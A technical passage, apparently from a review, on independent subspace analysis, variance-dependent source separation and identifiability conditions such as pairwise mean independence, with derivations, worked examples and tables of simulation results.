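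Cai and Li give necessary and sufficient conditions for the finest block structure to be unique up to the block ambiguity. The conditions are that no block can be split further and no direction in one block can be mixed with another block. Two blocks of size 1 violate the second condition if their entries have the same ratio in every matrix. For instance, if the entries are 1 and 1 in one matrix, 2 and 2 in the next and 5 and 5 in a third, every rotation of the two coordinates leaves all three matrices unchanged. Larger blocks can sometimes mix even when they are not identical.

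Their own algorithm finds the blocks by repeated splitting. It searches for a matrix X that satisfies CᵢX = XᵀCᵢ for every data matrix Cᵢ and has exactly two distinct eigenvalues, λ and μ. In coordinates that separate the two eigenspaces, every entry c of Cᵢ that links them must satisfy λc = μc. Since λ and μ differ, c = 0 and the matrices split into two blocks. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each block until no suitable X exists.

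With noise, X can satisfy the equation only approximately, so the user must choose a tolerance. Cai and Li prove that the method recovers the correct sizes and subspaces if the solution is unique and the noise is small enough, under some technical assumptions. They tested it on sets of ten 15 × 15 matrices with blocks of sizes 2, 3, 3 and 4. It left smaller entries outside the blocks than two competing methods that were given the sizes in advance, especially at the highest noise level. But even the highest noise level had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 1 for the entries of the blocks and the mixing matrix.

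*Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices* (Nordhausen and Oja, 2011) uses only three matrices to find the subspaces. A scatter matrix measures spread and changes under linear maps in the same way as a covariance matrix. The first two scatter matrices fix the coordinates, and the third shows which coordinates belong to the same subspace. The method requires the second matrix to have distinct eigenvalues after the data are whitened with the first.

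They tried it on 1,000 samples with one source on its own and two pairs of sources. The covariance matrix and a matrix of fourth moments gave poor estimates of the pairs, while two robust scatter matrices did better. In the coordinates from the robust matrices, one choice of third matrix showed correlations of −0.41 and −0.24 within the pairs and at most 0.10 in absolute value elsewhere. Because the choice of matrices strongly affected the result, they recommend trying several combinations on real data.

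### Ordinary ICA followed by grouping

Cardoso suspected from numerical experiments that ordinary ICA often finds the right subspaces and only leaves their coordinates in the wrong order. The mutual information between groups helps to explain why:

I(Y₁, …, Yₘ) = I(y₁, …, yₙ) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ),

where I(Yⱼ) is the mutual information among the outputs inside group j. The first term on the right is what ICA minimises, and reordering the outputs does not change it. One can therefore run ICA first and then choose groups with as much dependence inside them as possible. But minimising the first term on its own need not minimise the whole expression.

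Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that the two-step method works if the sources in every group satisfy an entropy condition. For a group with white sources u₁, …, u_d, the condition is

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_du_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for all weights with w₁² + … + w_d² = 1. No projection of the group may have less entropy than the corresponding weighted average over its axes. If the ICA cost H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) also has a minimum, the separation theorem allows one to search for the subspaces among the reorderings of the ICA solution, W_ISA = PW_ICA, where P is a permutation matrix.

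The proof shows that no rotation can bring the ICA cost below its value for the true sources. Each output yᵢ is a weighted sum of the sources, with squared weights Wᵢⱼ² that add up to 1. Because the groups are independent, the entropy power inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent variables, makes H(yᵢ) at least a weighted average of the entropies of its projections onto the groups. The entropy condition then bounds each projection by the sources in its own group. Together these steps give

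H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²H(sⱼ).

Adding this up over all outputs gives H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) ≥ H(s₁) + … + H(sₙ), since the squared entries in each column of W also add up to 1.

The condition needs to hold for only one set of perpendicular axes in each group, because the axes inside a group are ambiguous anyway. Szabó and colleagues list several distributions that satisfy it:

- **Spherical distributions.** All projections onto unit directions have the same entropy, so the two sides of the condition are equal. Elliptical distributions become spherical after whitening.
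- **Pairs unchanged by a 90-degree rotation.** If the projection onto one direction has the lowest entropy, so does the projection onto the perpendicular direction, and these two directions can serve as axes. Densities that depend only on |u₁|ᵖ + |u₂|ᵖ, for p > 0, are examples.
- **Certain weakly dependent pairs.** A criterion due to Takano guarantees the entropy power inequality for some variables that are not independent.

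A uniform distribution over an equilateral triangle violates the condition. Its projected entropy is lowest along the three altitudes, which are 60 degrees apart. Since no two altitudes are perpendicular, at most one can be an axis, and at least one lies between the axes. The condition would then require both axes to have the lowest entropy also, which is impossible because they cannot both be altitudes.

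The theorem guarantees that the method works when the condition holds but does not cover other distributions, so ICA may still separate two such triangles. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, state the theorem for groups of different sizes and describe the full range of suitable sources as an open question. They did not know whether their own test distributions satisfied the condition, although the method worked on them.

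The number of ways to group ICA's outputs can be enormous. For example, thirty outputs can form fifteen pairs in about 6 × 10¹⁵ ways. Szabó and colleagues therefore start with an arbitrary grouping and swap two outputs from different groups whenever this reduces the measured dependence between groups. They stop when a full pass brings no improvement. This greedy search often suffices, but they note that it is easy to construct cases where it fails.

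They score their tests by multiplying the estimated W by the true mixing matrix. If the subspaces are correct, each row and column of blocks in the product contains only one nonzero block. The Amari index measures the size of the other blocks on a scale from 0% (perfect recovery) to 100%.

In *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, Szabó and Lőrincz mixed 50 pairs of variables, each pair uniformly distributed over the shape of an English or Greek letter. With 30,000 samples of this 100-dimensional mixture, the average index was 0.58%, even though the theorem is not known to cover the letter distributions. For three spherical groups, which satisfy the condition, the index rose from 1.40% with 20 dimensions per group to 3.19% with 100.

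The index can be low even when some groups are wrong. In the FastISA simulations, Hyvärinen and Köster reported a log index of −6.2 for a successful run and −5 for a run that stopped at a local optimum. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to indices of about 0.2% and 0.7%.

The choice of dependence measure also affects the results. The test with letters applied cos(y) and cos(2y) to each output separately and used the covariances of the resulting values. This is fast but detects only dependence between pairs of outputs. Szabó and colleagues compared it with two kernel methods, which apply nonlinear functions to whole groups of outputs. On 2 to 15 letter-shaped pairs with 5,000 samples, the better kernel method had an average index between 1.18% and 1.54%.

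The difference was much larger for groups of three bits in which the third bit is the sum of the first two modulo 2. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. With two such groups and 5,000 samples, the kernel methods had an index of 0.0017%, while the cosine method's index was more than 15,000 times as large.

Póczos and colleagues extend the two-step method to an unknown number of groups with unknown sizes. They estimate the mutual information between every pair of ICA outputs and use it as an edge weight in a graph. A clustering algorithm then divides the graph into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. This method would fail for the three bits because all their pairwise weights would be zero.

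One test of the method used 30 hidden variables in ten groups of two to five, with 30,000 samples. The observations formed a 60-dimensional time series, so the dependence between successive samples was removed first. The recovered matrix had approximately the correct block pattern, but no numerical error was reported for it.

### Prior knowledge and wrong block sizes

The methods differ in what the analyst must supply and in how much of the result survives a mistake about the group sizes.

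| Method | Required in advance | Effect of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical likelihood | Group sizes and a density | A wrong size can change the estimated rotation |
| Block diagonalisation with fixed sizes | Group sizes | A wrong size can change the estimated rotation |
| Block diagonalisation with unknown sizes | A threshold or noise tolerance | A high value splits groups, and a low value merges them |
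| ICA followed by exchanges | Group sizes | The grouping is wrong, but the ICA outputs stay the same |
| ICA followed by clustering | A rule for cutting the graph | Groups split or merge, but the ICA outputs stay the same |

Suppose the sources form two groups of three, but the analyst asks for three pairs. At least one pair must then combine directions from both groups. With the spherical likelihood, the analyst has to estimate W again with the correct sizes, because the likelihood depends on them. If ICA came first and separated the groups correctly, its six outputs are still valid, and the analyst only has to regroup them.

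If the analyst assumes one group of four when there are really two independent pairs, the spherical likelihood cannot distinguish the two planes, because every rotation within the assumed group has the same likelihood. If the analyst instead splits a true spherical group of four into two pairs, every split fits equally well, so the two planes are arbitrary. Together they can still span the correct four-dimensional subspace, and the remaining dependence between the pairs is a sign that they belong in one group.

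## Can single sources be separated when their variances move together?

Subspace models recover only subspaces because they allow any kind of dependence within a group. Variance-dependent models allow sources to depend on each other only through their variances, which can rise and fall together in any pattern across all the sources. The goal is still to recover each direction separately.

### The model

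Each source is a product of two signals,

sᵢ(t) = σᵢ(t)zᵢ(t),

where t is time and the scale σᵢ(t) is never negative. If two people talk at once and pause at the same moments, σ₁ and σ₂ are the loudness of their voices, while z₁ and z₂ are the fine detail of the sound waves.

Kawanabe and Müller (2005), in *Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies*, assume that the signals zᵢ are independent of one another and of all the scales. Each zᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, and its values at different times are independent draws from one distribution. The scales may depend on one another in any way; for example, they may all be equal, or one may follow another after a delay. Topographic ICA also models each source as a signal times a scale, but it ties the scales to positions on a grid.

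The data can still determine single directions because the sources are independent for any given scales, and rotating them usually destroys this property.

### Using the order of the samples

Hyvärinen and Hurri proposed a way to separate such sources in 2004. Hyvärinen, in *Publications by topic*, calls it double-blind source separation and notes that it needs no parametric model of the dependence. After whitening, one looks for the orthogonal matrix W whose outputs y = Wx maximise

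J(W) = Σᵢⱼ [cov(yᵢ(t)², yⱼ(t − τ)²)]².

The sum runs over all pairs of outputs, including i = j, and τ is a fixed time lag. J is large when the energies of the outputs at one moment are strongly related to their energies τ steps earlier.

To see why this works, let K be the matrix of the sources' lagged energy covariances, with entries cov(sₖ(t)², sₗ(t − τ)²). Let Q = WA be the orthogonal matrix that turns the sources into the outputs, and let M contain the squares of its entries. Since the values of z at different times are independent with mean 0, the lagged energy covariances of the outputs are the entries of MKMᵀ. Every row and column of M sums to 1, so multiplying by M averages the entries of K and cannot increase the sum of their squares. If K has full rank, the sum stays the same only when M is a permutation matrix, which means that the outputs are the sources up to order and sign.

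For example, suppose two sources have lagged energy covariances of 0.5 with themselves and 0.3 with each other. At the correct rotation, J = 2(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.68. After rotating by another 45 degrees, all four covariances equal their original average, 0.4, and J falls to 4(0.4²) = 0.64.

This argument does not depend on the distribution of z, so z can even be Gaussian. The scales matter only through K, so the analyst does not need a formula for how they depend on one another. But not every K allows the sources to be separated. For example, if both sources have the same scale, all four entries of K are equal, and J is the same at every rotation.

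When the samples have no time order, as with photographs drawn at random, K is zero at every lag and the criterion cannot be used. The model itself may also no longer determine the directions. The four-point pair from the first section, with values (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), is an example. It fits the model as two signals that are never active together, where z₁ and z₂ are coin flips and in each sample exactly one of the two scales is zero. Rotated by 45 degrees, the same data are two independent coin flips with constant scales, which also fit the model. No method can distinguish these two descriptions using unordered samples alone, and ordinary ICA would return the independent coin flips even if the true signals were the ones that are never active together.

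Time order can resolve this. Suppose the signal active at one moment has a 90% chance of being active τ steps later. The lagged energy covariances are then 0.8 within each signal and −0.8 between them, so J = 4 · 0.8² = 2.56. After the 45-degree rotation, every square equals 1, so J = 0. The criterion therefore finds the signals that take turns. K is singular here, so full rank is sufficient but not necessary.

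### Why ordinary ICA often still works

Kawanabe and Müller asked whether ordinary ICA algorithms, which assume independence, can also separate variance-dependent sources. They used estimating functions, which can estimate one part of a model while leaving other parts unknown. A simple example is x − μ, whose expected value is zero when μ is the true mean, whatever the distribution of x. Setting its average over the samples to zero and solving for μ gives the sample mean, which is a valid estimate even when the distribution is unknown.

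In ICA the quantity of interest is the unmixing matrix B = A⁻¹. The unknown parts are the distributions of the zᵢ and the joint behaviour of the scales. An estimating function F(x, B) must have three properties:

- Its expected value is zero at the true B, whatever the unknown parts are.
- The derivatives of this expected value with respect to B form an invertible matrix, so that small errors in B have a visible effect.
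- It has a finite variance.

Many ICA algorithms maximise a likelihood based on an assumed source density, which need not be correct. With y = Bx, this leads to the function I − φ(y)yᵀ, where φ acts on each output separately and depends on the assumed density. Common choices are φ(y) = tanh(cy), with c > 0, and φ(y) = y³. For i ≠ j, the algorithm looks for outputs that make φ(yᵢ)yⱼ average to zero.

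This equation remains correct for variance-dependent sources. For fixed scales, zᵢ and zⱼ are independent, so the expected value of φ(sᵢ)sⱼ is

E[φ(σᵢzᵢ)] · σⱼ · E[zⱼ] = 0.

Since this holds for every set of scales, it also holds on average over them. In the first section's example of a shared scale, E[s₁²s₂²] is 2 instead of 1, but E[s₁³s₂] is still 0. The energy correlation does not enter the equation that the algorithm solves. Kawanabe and Müller note that the equation holds whenever the expected value of sⱼ does not depend on the other sources, which is a weaker assumption than variance dependence.

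The remaining conditions are mild. The average of φ(sᵢ)²sⱼ² must be finite, which excludes scales with extremely heavy tails. The derivative matrix must be invertible. For the cube and two sources with variance 1, this mainly requires

3E[s₁²s₂²] ≠ √(E[s₁⁴]E[s₂⁴]).

If the scales are independent of each other, the left side is 3, so the condition fails when both sources have the fourth moment of a Gaussian. If the sources share one scale, E[σ⁴] cancels from both sides and the condition becomes E[z₁⁴]E[z₂⁴] ≠ 9. It then fails for Gaussian z, as expected, because such a pair has a spherical distribution.

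Kawanabe and Müller extended the analysis to other algorithms. The widely used FastICA algorithm and JADE also have the true sources as a solution, even though the cumulant tensor that JADE is designed to diagonalise is not diagonal for these sources. An algorithm by Pham and Cardoso, which compares covariance matrices from successive blocks of the recording, works unless the scales are proportional to each other over time. SOBI uses correlations between a signal and its own past, which provide no information in this model because the values of each zᵢ at different times are independent.

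*Adaptive Blind Separation of Two Dependent Sources* (2019) also derives conditions under which algorithms for independent sources separate dependent ones. The conditions require certain symmetries in the joint density of the two sources. The paper leaves open which dependent sources are impossible to separate.

All these results are local. They guarantee that the equations have a solution near the true B that gets closer to it with more data, but the equations can have other solutions. In the example of signals that take turns, the true B satisfies the conditions for the cube, but the matrix that produces the independent coin flips also solves the equation.

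### What the experiments found

Kawanabe and Müller tested these predictions on mixtures of five artificial sources with 10,000 samples, repeating each test 100 times. They measured separation with a version of the Amari index that, with five sources, runs from 0 (perfect separation) to 40. The table gives the median index for six algorithms. "Two-peaked" means that z was usually close to one of two opposite values, and the Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

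| Scales | Distribution of z | Hyvärinen–Hurri | Likelihood, tanh | Likelihood, cube | FastICA, tanh | JADE | Pham–Cardoso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, persistent | Two-peaked | 0.52 | 8.25 | 11.32 | 9.25 | 10.79 | 1.19 |
| Random, persistent | Uniform | 0.70 | 0.30 | 27.77 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Different sine waves | Laplace | 0.79 | 0.17 | 29.97 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Different sine waves | Two-peaked | 0.27 | 19.21 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
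| One shared sine wave | Laplace | 6.45 | 0.39 | 28.37 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| One shared sine wave | Two-peaked | 22.05 | 26.53 | 0.14 | 27.04 | 26.49 | 27.08 |
| Correlated, no link over time | Laplace | 7.63 | 0.35 | 28.43 | 0.44 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Correlated, no link over time | Two-peaked | 18.56 | 27.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 27.08 |

The Hyvärinen–Hurri criterion did well on the first four datasets and badly on the last four, as expected from the condition on K. K is nearly singular when there is one shared sine wave and zero when there is no dependence over time.

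The top row repeats a test by Hyvärinen and Hurri in which ordinary ICA had failed. Kawanabe and Müller traced the failure to the choice of data. The changing scales had made the sources look almost Gaussian, so the quantities that ICA optimises hardly varied with the rotation. When they replaced the two-peaked z with a uniform one, FastICA and JADE worked.

The likelihood methods depended strongly on the choice of φ. Their gradient updates move away from the correct solution if φ does not suit the sources, so tanh failed on flat or two-peaked sources and the cube failed on sharply peaked ones. FastICA is less sensitive to this choice because it uses a form of Newton's method.

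Local and global results differ on the sixth dataset. Every method in the table failed on it except the likelihood with the cube. With 200,000 samples, however, JADE's index was below 0.11 in 92 of 100 runs, and FastICA succeeded in most runs when it had 50,000 samples and started from the true solution. Too few samples and poor local optima therefore explain much of the failure.

They also mixed real speech, edited to make the voices' loudness more similar. In one pair, one speaker counted to ten in English and the other in Spanish, and their scales had a correlation of 0.65. In a pair of Japanese recordings, the correlation was 0.74. For two sources, the index runs from 0 to 4. Its medians for the two pairs were 0.03 and 0.01 using the likelihood with tanh, and 0.02 and 0.19 using JADE. SOBI also worked, with medians of 0.01 and 0.14, although it should fail under the model. Successive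 values of a speech signal are correlated, so speech does not exactly satisfy the assumption on z.

### When the sources are also correlated

The model so far assumes that the sources are uncorrelated. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by using several datasets with different scales. The signals z may depend on one another in any way, including linearly, but their covariance matrix G must be the same in every dataset. A dataset whose scales are the diagonal entries of D has covariance matrix ADGDAᵀ, where A is the mixing matrix. The algorithm looks for one A, one G and a separate D for each dataset that together reproduce all the covariances.

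Xu and colleagues proved that these covariances determine A up to the order, scale and sign of its columns if the scales vary enough. Their theorem assumes (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)n/24 suitable datasets, which is 715 for ten sources, but they describe this number as sufficient, not necessary. In simulations with ten correlated sources, ten datasets of 5,000 samples each were enough to recover sources with an average correlation of 0.998 with the true ones, compared with 0.782 for FastICA. With 20 datasets of only 200 samples each, the average was 0.900.

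The sign of a source may still differ from one dataset to the next unless all the scales within each dataset have the same sign. The method also relies on A and G staying the same across datasets, and its accuracy fell gradually when Xu and colleagues let them vary.

### Estimating how variances influence one another

An analyst who wants to know how the scales depend on one another, for example to study how activity in one brain area affects another, could specify a joint model of all the scales and maximise the full likelihood. Kawanabe, in *New algorithms for blind separation when sources have spatial variance dependencies*, showed that this can give a wrong mixing matrix, even with unlimited data, if the assumed densities or dependences are wrong. Under a joint model, the estimate of σᵢ also uses the other sources, so the function that multiplies yⱼ depends on yⱼ itself, and the product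 need not average to zero.

Kawanabe instead estimated each scale from the recent values of its own source, which keeps the equation valid. On the Laplace sources with one shared sine wave, one version of this method had a median index of 0.37, slightly better than FastICA's 0.48.

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Source Separation and Higher-Order Causal Analysis of MEG and EEG*, separate sources in electrical (EEG) and magnetic (MEG) recordings of brain activity. They model each source as a weighted sum of its own past values plus a new part eᵢ(t) = σᵢ(t)zᵢ(t), where zᵢ is Gaussian. They estimate the sources first and model the scales σᵢ(t) afterwards, because the parameters interfere with each other when estimated together. They separate the sources by maximum likelihood, treating the weights and variances as constant within short blocks. This works if the sources have different weights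 or if their variances are not proportional over time.

They then model the envelopes, the slowly changing strengths of the signals, by adapting GARCH, a model that economists use for the variance of financial returns. With one time lag, the equation is

σᵢ(t)² = ωᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼeⱼ(t − 1)² + βᵢσᵢ(t − 1)².

Here ωᵢ is a constant, and βᵢ controls how long a change in variance lasts. If αᵢⱼ is not zero for another source j, a burst in source j changes the variance of source i at the next step. For instance, with α₁₂ = 0.05 and e₂ = 3, the burst adds 0.05 · 9 = 0.45 to the variance of source 1. If β₁ = 0.8, the β₁ term carries 0.8 · 0.45 = 0.36 over to the following step. A penalty on the coefficients sets weak links to zero.

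Zhang and Hyvärinen applied the model to a 12-minute MEG recording of one volunteer who received sounds, images and touches at separate times. They reduced 204 channels to 40 components and selected 17 that looked like brain activity. The estimated links divided these sources into two groups, one mainly visual and parietal and the other related to touch and movement. The links were positive within the groups and mainly negative between them.

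These links are causal only in the sense that past energy in one source helps predict the variance of another. A common cause can produce the same pattern. The stimuli never overlapped, so the negative links between the visual and touch groups may partly reflect the timing of the experiment. Zhang and Hyvärinen found that two of the main patterns of change shared by the envelopes were clearly correlated with the stimuli.

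Their GARCH model has no links between variances at the same moment. Chen, Zhang and Chan add such links in *Causal discovery with scale-mixture model for spatiotemporal variance dependencies*, but they apply their model directly to observed series, without a mixing matrix. They write the logarithm of each scale as a weighted sum of the other logarithms at the same moment and all the logarithms at earlier moments, plus a random disturbance. They proved that the links are unique if the disturbances are not Gaussian, the links at the same moment form no cycles, and some further technical conditions hold.

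The method needs a lot of data. With eight simulated series, it recovered the full causal order in 9% of trials with 1,000 samples and 92% with 10,000. For five stock indices from 2006 to 2012, it placed London's FTSE 100 first and the two American indices last. Two of the three competing methods placed an American index first. Chen and colleagues preferred their own result because European markets open before American ones, but they could not check the order independently with these data.

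In *Structural equations and divisive normalization for energy-dependent component analysis*, Hirayama and Hyvärinen estimate the mixing matrix and the links together, without using time order. They restrict z to the values 1 and −1, so that |sᵢ| equals σᵢ and the likelihood has an exact formula. In simulations with ten sources, including the links gave a better estimate of the mixing matrix than setting them to zero, especially when the dependence was strong. The data came from the assumed model, so the simulations did not test the case Kawanabe warned about, in which the assumed dependence is wrong.

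## How far can independence be weakened before single directions are lost?

Ordinary ICA can separate many variance-dependent sources, but its equations can also have wrong solutions. This raises the question of which assumptions weaker than independence make the true directions the only solution.

### Zeros in a single tensor

Independence makes every off-diagonal cumulant zero at every order. Mesters and Zwiernik instead require zeros at chosen positions in one tensor, such as the fourth-order cumulant tensor, and leave all other cumulants free. Whitening leaves only an orthogonal matrix Q unknown. Q can be any orthogonal matrix that preserves the required zeros when it rotates the source tensor. The directions are identifiable if all such matrices only reorder the sources or flip their signs.

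If all the off-diagonal entries of one tensor are zero, at any order d ≥ 3, this holds exactly when at most one diagonal entry is zero. To prove it, Mesters and Zwiernik turn the tensor into a polynomial. A diagonal tensor with diagonal entries T₁, …, Tₙ becomes T₁x₁ᵈ + … + Tₙxₙᵈ, whose second derivatives form a diagonal matrix with entries proportional to Tⱼxⱼᵈ⁻². Suppose the rotated tensor is also diagonal, but one new source mixes the old sources j and k. Comparing the second derivatives then gives

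Tⱼxⱼᵈ⁻² = Tₖxₖᵈ⁻²

for all values of xⱼ and xₖ. The two sides depend on different variables, so Tⱼ and Tₖ must both be zero.

This result already covers some variance-dependent sources. If sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ, the third-order entry (i, j, k) is E[σᵢσⱼσₖ] · E[zᵢzⱼzₖ], which is zero unless all three indices are equal. Skewed sources are therefore identifiable from the third-order tensor, however their variances depend on each other. But if the sources are symmetric, the diagonal entries are zero too, so the tensor contains no information about the directions.

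The fourth-order tensor of such sources is usually not diagonal, because energy correlations appear in the entries (i, i, j, j). Mesters and Zwiernik therefore allow any entry in which each index appears an even number of times. They proved that the directions are still identifiable if the sums

cⱼ = κ₁₁ⱼⱼ + κ₂₂ⱼⱼ + … + κₙₙⱼⱼ

are different for every source j.

Let C be the matrix whose entry (j, k) is the sum of κᵢᵢⱼₖ over i. Rotating the sources rotates C in the same way as a covariance matrix. For the true sources, C is diagonal with the sums cⱼ on its diagonal, because every κᵢᵢⱼₖ with j ≠ k contains some index an odd number of times and is therefore zero. The source directions are thus eigenvectors of C, with eigenvalues cⱼ. If these sums are all different, C has only one set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so they identify the source directions.

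When all sources share one scale, the condition on the sums simply means that the signals zⱼ have different fourth moments.

Mesters and Zwiernik also asked how few zeros are enough. A rotation of n sources has n(n − 1)/2 angles, so at least that many equations are needed. Setting the entries (i, j, …, j) to zero for i < j gives exactly this many equations and leaves finitely many rotations, but in general some of them are wrong. Mesters and Zwiernik conjectured that also setting the same entries to zero for i > j would remove the wrong ones, and proved this for two sources.

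### Pairwise mean independence

The conjectured pattern of zeros has a statistical meaning. Ribot and colleagues call sources pairwise mean independent if

E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ] for all i ≠ j.

Knowing one source may change the variance of another but must not change its expected value, and this must hold whichever of the two is known. For example, let s₁ be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let s₂ = s₁² − 1/3. Knowing s₂ leaves two equally likely values of s₁ that average to zero, so the expected value of s₁ doesn't change. But knowing s₁ determines s₂, so the expected value of s₂ does change, and the pair fails the condition.

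Full mean independence is stronger than pairwise mean independence because it requires each source's expected value to stay the same even when all the other sources are known. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and s₃ = s₁s₂. Any two of the sources are independent, so all three are pairwise mean independent. But s₁ and s₂ together determine s₃, so the sources are not fully mean independent.

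For sources with mean zero, pairwise mean independence gives

E[sᵢsⱼᵈ⁻¹] = E[sⱼᵈ⁻¹ · E[sᵢ | sⱼ]] = 0.

The cumulant with indices (i, j, …, j) is a sum of products of moments. Each product contains one factor in which sᵢ appears once, either alone or multiplied by a power of sⱼ. That factor is zero, so the cumulant is zero. Garrote-López and Stephenson had already shown this direction.

Ribot and colleagues added the converse. If these entries vanish at every order and the function K from the definition of cumulants is finite near zero, the sources are pairwise mean independent. The zeros imply that E[sᵢ | sⱼ], which is a function of sⱼ, is uncorrelated with every power of sⱼ. When K is finite near zero, powers of sⱼ can approximate any function of sⱼ with finite variance, so E[sᵢ | sⱼ] must be zero.

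Pairwise mean independence requires far fewer zeros than independence does. The table counts them for ten sources at order four.

| Assumption | Entries that must be zero | Entries that can be nonzero |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 705 | 10 |
| Mean independence | 660 | 55 |
| Independence of every pair | 135 | 580 |
| Pairwise mean independence | 90 | 625 |

All variance-dependent sources qualify, since each zᵢ has mean zero whatever the scales and the other signals are.

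### The proof through eigenvectors

The main theorem of Ribot and colleagues concerns the model x = As, where the matrix A is invertible. If the sources are pairwise mean independent and sufficiently general, which excludes sources whose cumulants satisfy certain additional polynomial equations, then A is identifiable up to the order and scale of its columns.

The proof uses eigenvectors of tensors. A unit vector v is an eigenvector of a symmetric tensor T if multiplying T by v along all but one of its indices gives a multiple of v. For a matrix, this is the usual definition. The eigenvectors of the sources' cumulant tensor are the projection directions at which the cumulant of the projected sources has zero slope, such as its maxima and minima.

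Multiplying T in this way by the axis of source j gives the vector with entries Tᵢⱼ…ⱼ for i = 1, …, n. This vector is a multiple of the axis exactly when Tᵢⱼ…ⱼ = 0 for every i ≠ j. So every source axis is an eigenvector of T exactly when T has all the zeros that pairwise mean independence requires.

Mixing whitened sources rotates the axes and the eigenvectors together, so the columns of the orthogonal mixing matrix are perpendicular eigenvectors of the data's tensor. The columns are identifiable if the tensor has no other complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one such set, apart from signs. A tensor can have many more eigenvectors than dimensions. For example, a diagonal fourth-order tensor in ten dimensions with no zeros on the diagonal has 29,524 eigenvectors, counting complex ones.

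Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) proved in *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors* that the perpendicular set is nevertheless unique for a generic tensor that has one. "Generic" means that any exceptions satisfy an additional polynomial equation. This settled Mesters and Zwiernik's conjecture.

To apply this result, Ribot and colleagues had to show that the cumulants of real distributions are not all exceptions to it. They checked this with two independent sources that have positive fourth cumulants λ₁ and λ₂. Besides the two axes, the sources' tensor has eigenvectors along (1/√λ₁, 1/√λ₂) and (1/√λ₁, −1/√λ₂). These two are perpendicular only if λ₁ = λ₂, so for unequal cumulants the axes are the only perpendicular pair of eigenvectors. For any pairwise mean independent sources, almost every weighted blend with such independent sources then has a generic tensor.

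The proof needs only one suitable tensor, so it can also cover sources that are not pairwise mean independent. For example, let s₁ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let s₂ = (s₁² − 1)/√2. Then s₁ determines s₂, but the fourth-order entries (1, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1, 1) are both zero. The fourth cumulants of s₁ and s₂ are 0 and 12, and this difference is enough to identify the directions.

### Dropping one condition

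Ribot and colleagues present pairwise mean independence as the weakest assumption of its kind. They state that if even one of its n(n − 1) conditions is dropped, a generic cumulant tensor no longer determines the directions.

Suppose there are two sources, the cumulant order is even, and s₁ is mean independent of s₂ but s₂ is not mean independent of s₁. Then only the entry (1, 2, …, 2) has to be zero, so only the axis of s₂ has to be an eigenvector. The cumulant of a projection has both a maximum and a minimum as the direction turns through a half circle, so there is always a second eigenvector, which is generally not perpendicular to the first. The required entry is zero whichever of the two eigenvectors an analyst chooses as the second axis.

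The result does not extend to every odd order. When the order is odd, reversing a direction reverses the sign of the cumulant, so the maximum and minimum lie on the same line and may provide only one eigenvector. For instance, if the third cumulant of the projection onto (cos θ, sin θ) equals sin θ, the axis of s₂ is the only real eigenvector. In this case, the one remaining condition identifies the directions, as it does for all tensors sufficiently similar to this one.

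The proof for three or more sources also has a gap. It rotates only the two axes whose condition was dropped, which can break a condition involving a third source. At order four, rotating s₁ towards s₂ generally makes the entry (3, 1, 1, 1) nonzero if (3, 1, 1, 2) is nonzero. Counting equations also suggests a problem, since five conditions remain for three sources but a rotation has only three angles. The claim that pairwise mean independence is the weakest possible assumption is therefore best supported for two sources.

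### Exact conditions for two sources

For two sources, one can work out exactly which tensors are exceptions. Let a = cos θ and b = sin θ, and rotate the sources to

y₁ = as₁ + bs₂ and y₂ = −bs₁ + as₂.

If the sources are pairwise mean independent, the third-order entries that have to vanish for y₁ and y₂ are

κ(y₁, y₁, y₂) = ab(−aκ₁₁₁ + bκ₂₂₂),
κ(y₁, y₂, y₂) = ab(bκ₁₁₁ + aκ₂₂₂).

The squares of the two brackets sum to κ₁₁₁² + κ₂₂₂². Unless both third cumulants are zero, at least one bracket is nonzero, so ab must be zero. That leaves only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which reorder the sources and change their signs. The third-order tensor therefore identifies the directions exactly when at most one of the two third cumulants is zero.

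At order four, the corresponding entries are

κ(y₁, y₁, y₁, y₂) = ab[−a²κ₁₁₁₁ + 3(a² − b²)κ₁₁₂₂ + b²κ₂₂₂₂],
κ(y₁, y₂, y₂, y₂) = ab[−b²κ₁₁₁₁ − 3(a² − b²)κ₁₁₂₂ + a²κ₂₂₂₂].

The two entries sum to ab(κ₂₂₂₂ − κ₁₁₁₁). If the two fourth cumulants differ, both entries can be zero only when ab = 0, so the directions are unique. If the fourth cumulants have the same value κ, the first entry becomes ab(a² − b²)(3κ₁₁₂₂ − κ), and the second is its negative. Both are then zero at 45 degrees, where a² = b². If κ also equals 3κ₁₁₂₂, both are zero at every angle.

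The shared-scale example from the first section shows all three outcomes. In it, z₁ and z₂ share a scale σ, and σ² is 0 or 2 with equal chance, so κ₁₁₂₂ is 1 and each fourth cumulant is 2E[zᵢ⁴] − 3. E[zᵢ⁴] is 3 for a Gaussian zᵢ and 1 for a random sign.

| z₁ and z₂ | κ₁₁₁₁ | κ₁₁₂₂ | κ₂₂₂₂ | Rotations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Gaussian | 3 | 1 | 3 | Every rotation |
| Both random signs | −1 | 1 | −1 | The true one and a 45-degree turn |
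| One Gaussian, one random sign | 3 | 1 | −1 | Only the true one |

The last column ignores reorderings and sign changes.

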